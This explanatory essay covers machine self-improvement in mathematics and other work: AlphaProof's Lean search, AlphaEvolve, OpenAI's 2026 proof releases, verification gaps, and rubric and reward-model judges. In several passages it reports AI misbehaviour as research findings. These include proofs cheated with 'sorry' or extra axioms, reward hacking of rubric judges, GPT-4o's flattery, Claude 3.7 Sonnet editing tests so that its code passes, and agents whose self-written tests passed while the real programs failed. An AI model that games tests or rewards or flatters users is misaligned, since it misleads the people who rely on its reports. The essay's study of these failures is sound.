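AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days using only the rules of Go. None of the language model loops described here has shown steady improvement over a comparably long run. R-Zero peaked after at most three rounds. Absolute Zero's models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were still improving on tasks like their own after 200 training steps, by which point the 3-billion-parameter model had levelled off. The best case for continued improvement is *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that can also process images. An 8-billion-parameter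 Qwen model's average score on visual mathematics problems rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and to 56.6% after two more. The score was still rising, but five rounds are too few to show that it would keep doing so, since R-Zero's largest models had also shown no sign of levelling off before they peaked.

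## Formal proofs and open problems in mathematics

A Python interpreter can compute what a program returns for a given input, which was enough to check the tasks in Absolute Zero. Showing that a statement holds for every number requires a mathematical proof, because an interpreter can't try them all. A proof assistant can check such a proof even if the statement was an open problem.

### How Lean checks a proof

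Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. Taylor uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that Lean has checked.

In Lean, a statement is a type, which specifies what counts as a proof of it, and a proof is an object of that type. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give an example with a one-line proof:

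```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any claims P and Q, if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The second line is the proof, a function that takes a pair, hp (a proof of P) and hq (a proof of Q), and returns it in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, its core program, checks that the first item returned proves Q and the second proves P. They do, so Lean accepts the theorem. If the function returned ⟨hp, hq⟩ instead, Lean would reject it, because the first item would prove P where the statement requires a proof of Q.

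People usually write long proofs with tactics instead. These are short commands that change what remains to be proved, and Lean builds the proof object from them. Nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel checks the finished object.

A model can still cheat by writing "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, or by declaring new axioms, from which almost anything may follow. A training program that rewards accepted proofs has to block both. AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, rejects any proof that contains "sorry" or relies on axioms other than Lean's three standard ones. The kernel can also have bugs, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions one found this year.

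### Eighty million problems for AlphaProof

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean, treating what remains to be proved as the board position and each tactic as a move. A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps are left.

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but every theorem is a separate starting point, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements to prove. Its developers prepared it in four stages:

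1. The network pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, from which they had removed all Lean code.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from the human-written proofs in Mathlib.
3. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and trained on the proofs it found.

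DeepMind used more computing power to translate the problems than to train a model to solve them. The translation took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and the reinforcement learning took about 80,000, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Imitating Mathlib took about 10 TPU days.

The translator's training data started with about 2,500 problems that experts had formalised by hand. Hubert and colleagues then had the translator work on problems that already had an expert formalisation, and a small version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the two formalisations were equivalent. They added the translations that were proved equivalent to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. Lean could check a translation this way only when an expert formalisation existed. Experts judged 60% of the translator's formalisations of 50 Olympiad problems correct.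 The rate was 81% in algebra and 33% in combinatorics.

A wrong translation can still be useful for training. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena gives an example of a typical mistake, a formal version that also lets a, b and c be zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. AlphaProof attempts both proofs and disproofs, so it could disprove this version and learn from a correct argument, though a far easier one than the original problem requires.

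### Search and training

AlphaProof prioritizes statements that it has rarely tried or that it solves only some of the time. It gives lower priority to statements that it always or never solves, for the same reason that a model learns nothing from such problems in GRPO. When it fails to solve a statement, it gets more time for its next attempt at that statement.

AlphaProof's search resembles AlphaZero's, but Lean has no list of legal moves, since a tactic can be any piece of text. Instead, the network samples a few tactics, and the program discards those that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same result. It samples more tactics in promising places. AlphaProof can only try tactics that its network writes at least occasionally, so its search depends more than AlphaZero's on what the network can already do.

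Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proofs. The search then concentrates on the part that looks hardest, and counts the distance to the end of the proof along the longest branch. If T steps remain, the position has the value

Q = γ^(T−1)

where γ is a constant below 1. A position one step from the end has a value of 1. With γ = 0.99, a position ten steps from the end has a value of about 0.91.

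The network learns to predict the next tactic and the number of steps left at each point in the proofs and disproofs that the search found. It learns nothing from failed attempts. A tenth of its examples still come from Mathlib, and the rest come from its own search.

In the smaller experiments with an invented language and with programs that transform text, models that imitated only their own successes soon levelled off. AlphaProof kept improving over about a million training steps. Much of the difference probably comes from its search, which finds proofs that the network would rarely write in a single attempt, and from its enormous range of problems.

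Training extended what the system could solve. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem, and earlier versions could not reach that share even with far more search. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of first attempts, because a long search takes the place of many attempts. But it compares overall scores, so it doesn't show which individual problems the earlier versions could not solve.

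### Further training for one hard problem

When AlphaProof still can't solve a problem, a copy of it trains further on that problem and hundreds of thousands of variants. Gemini writes the variants, which include simpler versions, more general versions, possible intermediate results and similar problems. The most promising variants serve as examples for writing more. The principle is the same as in the experiments where easier levels prepared a model for harder ones, except that here a model writes the easier problems.

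The table shows the share of problems solved on two test sets: 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Average computing time per problem, on one chip | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
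| 500 days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues present the last two rows as gains beyond what search can achieve, but they compare up to 500 days of training with only 12 hours of search. Each doubling of search time added about 1.2 percentage points on the Olympiad problems. From 12 hours of search to 500 days of training, each doubling of time added about 1.5 points. Training on variants therefore looks only slightly better than if the search trend had continued, although search alone might well have levelled off long before 500 days.

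The 2024 Olympiad provided new problems. Experts translated the five that were not about geometry into Lean by hand, which took more than a day for one of them. For problems that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong ones for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6. It then proved the correct answers to all three, after two to three days of training on variants of each problem. Only five human contestants had solved problem 6. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

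### AlphaEvolve: programs in place of proofs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, looks for better programs instead of proofs. A person supplies a first program and a second one that scores it. Each round then has three steps:

1. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a Gemini model with their scores.
2. The model suggests a change.
3. The scoring program runs the new version, and AlphaEvolve stores it with its score.

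AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 7 multiplications for 2-by-2 matrices, so applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such methods, and that program found the new one. The result can be checked exactly by multiplying out the formulas and confirming that they give the matrix product for all possible entries.

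Gemini's parameters do not change during this process. Progress accumulates in the stored programs, which become part of the next prompt. A better program in the prompt can make a still better one likely, even if the model would practically never have written it from scratch. The results were clearly worse when the developers had the model revise the same initial program every time. A model can therefore go well beyond what it produces in a single sample without any training, provided a checker scores the intermediate steps. The developers name distillation, which would mean training a later model on the results, as a natural next step.

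### Open problems in 2026

AlphaProof's test problems came from competitions, so people already knew the solutions. In 2026, general-purpose models began to prove results that nobody had proved before.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer, presents results on ten problems with no progress on the main question for at least ten years. An unreleased model found the arguments. People prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised each proof in Lean. Lean therefore confirmed arguments that the model had already found in ordinary mathematical language, whereas AlphaProof uses Lean to check every step during its search.

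In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is about 100 years of agent time.

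The largest release came on October 6, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions thus cover about 6% of the problems the model tried. Counterexamples, which a model might find by trial and error, make up only 21% of the results.

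One of the papers concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, still open at the time, states that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had shown that these zeros lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, but within it they had ruled out only a narrowing region along each edge. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry rules out a quarter of the strip.

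OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena. This is only weak evidence that Lean prevents such errors, because if errors were equally common in papers with and without code, all three withdrawn papers would lack code about 17% of the time.

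### What a proof costs

The average result in October used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between 1 million and 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The zeta result did not come from the standard procedure and presumably cost much more.

These figures cover only the successes. The model tried nearly eleven problems for each one on which it made progress, so each result cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000 if failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones.

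Failures are harder to count for the ten results from the summer. OpenAI says the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour of about 500 attempts. If the rumour is true and each attempt cost as much as the average success, each result cost about $10,000.

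October's success rate of about 9%, counting partial progress, is high for open problems. The cost estimates leave out the work of choosing the problems and checking the papers without Lean code.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. This check is easy for the zeta result because the statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

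Other statements are much harder to read. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions in its statement take about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a mistake in the list would probably have made the statement false.

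Of 290 results in the October release that have Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said the code did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Xena sees no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but many had not been done by mid-November.

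Some mathematicians worry about what happens as such code accumulates. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

Mistranslation does less harm in training, because a proof of the wrong statement is still a correct proof. AlphaProof learned from millions of statements that its translator may have got wrong. The mistake matters when a developer uses the proof as evidence that a model solved a particular problem, or trains a model to translate mathematics into Lean.

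### New to people and new to the model

A new proof may support three claims: that it was absent from human text, that the starting model practically never produced it, and that training on it improves the next model. The evidence for each claim comes from different cases.

| Case | Did people already have a proof or method? | Could the starting model already find it? | Did training on such results improve a model? |
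|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof on past Olympiad problems | Yes, in ordinary language | Many apparently not, even with far more search | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication | Not with 48 multiplications | Probably not in a single attempt | Not tested |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Yes, in ordinary language | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's October results | No | Yes, for the model that wrote them | Unknown |

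The October results strongly support the first claim. A problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades is unlikely to have a solution in the training text, but the ideas used to solve it can still come from there. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. The origin of the Navier–Stokes method is disputed. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

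A proof that no person has ever written down can still be well within a model's practical support. Suppose OpenAI's model made one attempt at each of the 4,000 problems. On average, at most about 40 of the 372 results would then have come from problems it had less than a 1% chance of solving. It would have had at least a 1% chance on each of the other 330 or so, and so would very probably solve any one of them within 300 attempts. Most of these proofs were therefore well within its practical support.

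This depends on what counts as one attempt. A run of 1 million to 20 million tokens is as long as 200 to 4,000 typical answers in RLVR experiments, at 5,000 tokens each, and the model can try and reject many ideas during one run. With a shorter limit, it could not have produced most of the proofs.

To find out whether training extended the model's reach, researchers would need to give an earlier version the same problems and the same amount of time. OpenAI's announcement includes no such comparison. The October results are therefore not evidence for or against the claim that a model cannot learn to go beyond its starting model's practical support. AlphaProof provides better evidence, even though the problems it worked on were old.

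The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is new in a narrower sense, because the mathematics was known but nobody had written all of it in Lean. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model completed the formal proof in September by following a published 1995 account of the original proof.

### Whether the proofs make good training data

AlphaProof is the only case here in which researchers trained a model on its own proofs and measured the effect. Its scores on problems held out of the training set rose throughout the main training. OpenAI did not mention training on the new proofs in either of its two announcements.

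The finished papers would add very little training text. If all 722 were as long as the 199-page zeta paper, they would total roughly 100 million tokens, or about three millionths of what DeepSeek used to pretrain its larger V4 model. The reasoning behind the proofs is much longer, perhaps several billion tokens for the successful runs, but OpenAI published only ten summaries of it.

People have written very little Lean code. AlphaProof first learned from about 5 million tokens of human-written tactics, while Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Computing power has thus already produced far more formal mathematics than AlphaProof had from people. It is unclear how much a model could learn from such code, since much of it may be repetitive.

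A correct proof can also teach people very little. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that mathematicians value solutions mainly as a sign of understanding, and that companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion".

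Their objection concerns human understanding, and a proof that doesn't interest mathematicians might still be useful to a model. AlphaProof, for example, learned from millions of such proofs. But a model learns little from a proof it could easily have written itself, even if the problem is famous.

Training on the October proofs would most likely help the model by making it faster. If it learned to find in ten minutes proofs that had taken three hours, three hours might be enough for problems it had failed to solve. AlphaGo Zero improved in this way, when its network learned to immediately play moves that used to require a search. OpenAI could test this by training two copies of the model, one with the new proofs and one without, and giving both the roughly 3,600 problems on which the original made no progress.

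## Work that no program can check

Lean can check a proof because the formal statement fixes in advance what counts as success. Few other kinds of work have such a standard. Readers disagree about which of two essays is better. A company that follows a consultant's advice sees one outcome, which also depends on luck and competitors, and never finds out where different advice would have led. An institute that funds one research project out of ten may wait years to learn whether it chose well, and it learns nothing about the other nine. Laboratory experiments give an answer that doesn't depend on opinion, but they take materials and weeks of waiting, and a failure may only mean that a sample was contaminated.

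Experts can judge work that no program can check. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes OpenAI's GDPval test, which has more than 1,000 tasks, such as preparing a tax return, from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's and pick the better one.

Having experts grade each answer is practical for a test but not for training. In the mathematics training run by Cheng and colleagues, the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step for 200 steps, or about 1.6 million attempts in total. At ten minutes per attempt, grading them would take one expert about 140 working years.

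### Forecasting and the late check

Forecasts seem easier to check, since every outcome eventually becomes known. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

A single outcome is a very noisy reward for a forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22, where lower is better. But three times in ten the event doesn't happen, and then the worse forecaster gets the better score. They would have to answer about 340 independent questions like this one before the better forecaster's expected lead reached two standard errors.

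Rewards for forecasting also arrive late. If questions take three months to settle, so does the first reward. A developer can avoid the wait by using past questions. The result of an election, for example, doesn't depend on the forecast, so the developer can score any number of new forecasts against it. But a model that has read about the result can recall it instead of predicting it. Training would then reward memory, and the model would score very well on past questions but do worse on questions about the future.

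One remedy is to use only events that happened after the model's training text ends. If the text ended a year ago, that leaves one year of questions, which become useless for the next model because it will have read newer text. Some answers still leak, because a page with an old date may contain later edits and a search tool may return an article written after the event. The questions are also not independent, since a single recession could settle hundreds of them.

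### The generation-verification gap

If no outside check is available, the model may still be better at judging answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. For a model f that writes answers and a model g that judges them,

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

- J is the average true quality of the answers, for example the share that are correct.
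- û_g is the score that g gives to an answer.
- w turns this score into a weight, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it.
- f[w(û_g)] is the distribution of f's answers after this weighting.

Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right. When it judges its own answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a gap of zero, and training on its choices teaches the model nothing about correctness.

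Measured gaps are much smaller than the one in this example. In mathematics, Song and colleagues found gaps of roughly 1 to 5 points for Qwen2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, depending on how they asked the model to judge. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every size, even though the largest model answered 41% correctly. Their explanation is that a model that never learned who won a match cannot recognise the winner either.

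A task can also be easy to check in theory but too hard for the model to check. On small sudoku puzzles, most models were no better at selecting correct solutions than at producing them. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 was an exception. It solved only 9% of the puzzles, but 26% of the solutions it selected were correct.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, study the gap between recognising a correct answer and producing one. They distinguish computational gaps, as in sudoku, from factual and aesthetic ones, and find that factual gaps exist. When they taught invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, to eight models, the models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

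The two results differ partly because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues created theirs by altering the true scores, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes, as it would in self-training. A model is more likely to find its own mistakes plausible.

A model can recognise a fact only if it has seen it. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini models recalled facts no more accurately when they spent more computing power on reasoning. Longer reasoning often helps in mathematics because the answer follows from the question. A model used as a fact-checker may also accept outdated facts, since models that had learned the new version of a fact often still accepted the old one.

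### Learned reward models

For work such as essays, developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they preferred. It can then score millions of new answers without further human effort.

The trouble is that training finds the reward model's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

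score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias might be a preference for long answers or confident ones. Suppose a model writes three kinds of essay equally often. The first has a true quality of 7, the second 6 and the third 3, but the judge adds 1.5 points to the second because it is long. The reweighting formula for reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each kind by e^(β · score), where a larger β means stronger training:

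| Strength of training, β | Average score from the judge | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

Mild training mostly removes the bad essays, which the judge can detect. Strong training then replaces the best essays with long ones, so true quality falls while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, and *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found the same pattern in experiments with learned reward models.

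GPT-4o, a product with a very large audience, tended to flatter its users. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) attribute this partly to OpenAI's training on user preferences.

### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of smaller ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

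r = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Say a rubric for a question about chest pain requires the answer to recommend an ambulance (weight 1.0), ask about other symptoms (0.7), mention family history (0.3) and avoid naming a drug before asking about allergies (0.9). An answer that meets all of these except the second earns 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. In a variant that worked slightly better, the judge reads the rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

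They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, for which physicians had written the rubrics:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
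| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly beat an unaided rating, and models could write them about as well as physicians when given a good answer to work from. However, HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and the main evaluations used the same judge model as the training, GPT-4o-mini, so the improvement there may partly reflect this overlap. The improvement on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, is stronger evidence, but it was at most 7% in relative terms.

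Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, give reason for doubt in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a similar Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models check its verdicts. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly accepted at each checkpoint, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. In these rejected cases, the answer often met only one of a criterion's two requirements or was merely on the right topic.

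With a better judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions. But the answers still got worse in ways that the rubrics didn't cover. The three strong models chose the trained model's answer on 86% of medical questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but chose the starting model's answer on 78% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

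About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong, so a model can score higher by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and their reference judges were also models, not doctors. Still, a gap this large between two judgements by the same models is hard to dismiss.

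### Changing the target during training

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, try to make a judge harder to exploit. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to write short fiction, and its only judge was a frozen copy of itself:

1. The model writes a group of stories for the same prompt.
2. The judge compares every pair on one criterion. A story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.
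3. After every 100 training steps, a new criterion joins the list. The newest one always gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest.

Every comparison has a winner and a loser, so the average reward in a group is always one half. As in self-play, the model can't reach the maximum reward and stop learning.

Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons. On FictionBench, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model won 74%, compared with 58% for a model trained on a fixed rubric, and it was still improving after 1,000 steps. On another writing test, the trained model scored 80.9, only slightly above the fixed-rubric model's 80.3. The score before training was 77.0.

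This result is good evidence against the claim that computing power yields useful training data only where a checker exists. Human readers judged that the model's fiction had improved, and the method used no stronger model and no new human examples. But the starting model was small, and readers may prefer its new stories to its old ones without thinking they are good. The method also starts from a fixed list of criteria, so part of the judgement about what makes a good story comes from outside the loop.

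### Verifiers that learn from reference solutions

A model that can't find the mistake in its own solution may find it easily when it sees a correct one. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use this to train a verifier:

1. A model attempts a problem.
2. A copy of the model that sees the reference solution judges the attempt and explains what is wrong.
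3. A second copy, which sees only the problem and the attempt, learns to give the same feedback. A separate reward also encourages correct verdicts.
4. In the tests, the second copy comments on new attempts and the first model revises them, for up to 20 rounds.

Without this training, the verifier's scores rose from round to round while the solutions hardly improved. On science questions that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, the model got 1.5% right without a verifier, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with a trained one. A Qwen3 model about 30 times larger got 8.0% right without a verifier. On the hardest mathematics problems, the trained verifier brought the small model only to 5.5%.

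Practice with the verifier's feedback also improved the model's unaided first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it to revise its work in response to the verifier. The share of correct first attempts rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest mathematics problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on a somewhat easier set. The same amount of additional ordinary training produced no improvement.

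All these problems had known answers, which provided the reward. The method makes better use of a checker but doesn't replace one. A reference would probably help less for an essay, because two good essays on the same subject may have almost nothing in common.

### Tests that pass while the work fails

Programming counts as a checkable domain, but tests cover only part of what matters. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench turns past changes to public software projects into practice tasks. A change qualifies if at least one of the project's tests fails before it, every test that failed passes after it, and no other test breaks. Of 450,000 changes, 21,336 (about 5%) became tasks.

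A model's code can pass its tests and still be badly organised or fail on cases that nobody tested. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Models can also tamper with the tests. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited them instead of fixing its code.

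Some work can be checked more fully than other work. Lean checks a proof against everything in the formal statement, while a test suite checks only the cases its author thought of. A rubric has the same limit as a test suite, and its reliability also depends on how well the judge model can read the work.

The problem gets worse when the model writes its own tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write programs that play old Atari games. In each of ten rounds, an agent could revise both its program and its tests. The researchers measured the program's real score but hid it from the agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ended with perfect results on its own tests in all five games, but its Pong program lost 21 to 0, the worst possible result.

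They then added a sealed check. After each round, a separate program compared the new version with the old one on hidden games and told the agent only whether it had accepted the change. In Breakout, a human player scores about 30 and random play 1.7:

| Model | Result on its own tests (maximum 1) | Real score without the sealed check | Real score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 15.2 |
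| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.00 | 5.4 | 20.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.99 | 19.1 | 35.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.94 | 9.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.91 | 7.9 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.77 | 5.6 | 13.5 |

These are averages of three runs that varied widely, but every model did better with the check. GPT-5.5's advantage almost disappeared when the agent could also see the hidden scores.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on self-checking. Let α be the chance of rejecting a good change and β the chance of accepting a harmful one. Then

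α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV measures how well the evidence visible to the agent separates good changes from harmful ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, however carefully the agent thinks. More computing power can't help unless it produces better evidence.

Ten yes-or-no answers, which carry at most ten bits of outside information, were enough to double the real score for four of the six models in this experiment. A program can produce those answers in minutes for Atari, but each answer might take a year for business advice.

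### Does training in mathematics and code improve other work?

These substitutes would matter little if skills learned in checkable domains carried over to everything else, but the evidence for that is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tests in other fields, one model's score rose while the other's fell. Adding programming problems improved Qwen's programming but didn't consistently help it elsewhere.

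Training on worked mathematics solutions was even riskier and made Gemma worse on every kind of test outside mathematics. Qwen's scores fell less, possibly because the solutions came from another Qwen model and were closer to its own output.

These models have 12 and 14 billion parameters and were trained for 200 steps. AI companies train much larger models for longer, but the known results look similar. According to Patel and AJ, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model built on GPT-4o, improved most in fields with checkable answers. Motwani and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks has since widened.

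Cheng and colleagues' theory of strategies offers an explanation. Training on mathematics would help with a legal question if both reward the same strategy, such as working through cases one by one. It would hurt if the legal question calls for a strategy that the training has made rare. The outcome is hard to predict without trying it.

### What companies pay for practice

AI companies don't seem to be relying on transfer, since they spend heavily on practice for particular kinds of work. They usually buy environments, which are pieces of software where a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Kourabi and Patel, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. A working copy of a website such as DoorDash, on which a model can practise ordering food, often costs about $20,000. OpenAI had bought hundreds of these copies,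 which comes to several million dollars at that price.

Most of that money pays programmers to build the copy and specialists, such as doctors or accountants, to devise the tasks, write solutions and set the criteria for a reward. Once the environment exists, more practice takes only computing power. If a model makes 100,000 attempts in a $20,000 environment, the environment costs 20 cents per attempt, and the next model can reuse it.

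A program can use a copied website to check whether the model ordered the right meal, but not to find out how real customers would respond to a new menu. AI companies also spend much more on human work than one might guess from the price of copied websites. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, one of the firms that supply these companies with human experts and their work, has revenue of nearly $1 billion a year.

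### Can better algorithms make up for missing practice?

Reed doubts that automated AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence in every field. Models get good at what they practise, and for most jobs the training text contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Claude, for example, can write convincingly about strategy in the board game Dominion but doesn't play it well. Even if automated research produced an algorithm that learned more from each example, it wouldn't help with jobs for which there are no examples.

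Reed also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. Researchers inside a data centre, human or AI, couldn't tell whether a skill learned in simulation works outside it. And some of the data don't exist yet, because people reveal what they want from a product only when they can buy it. Models would therefore have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

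Forethought responds to the same kind of objection by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trains it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. AI researchers could likewise use digital tasks to develop an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person needs, then apply it to real jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain more than 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of such a breakthrough.

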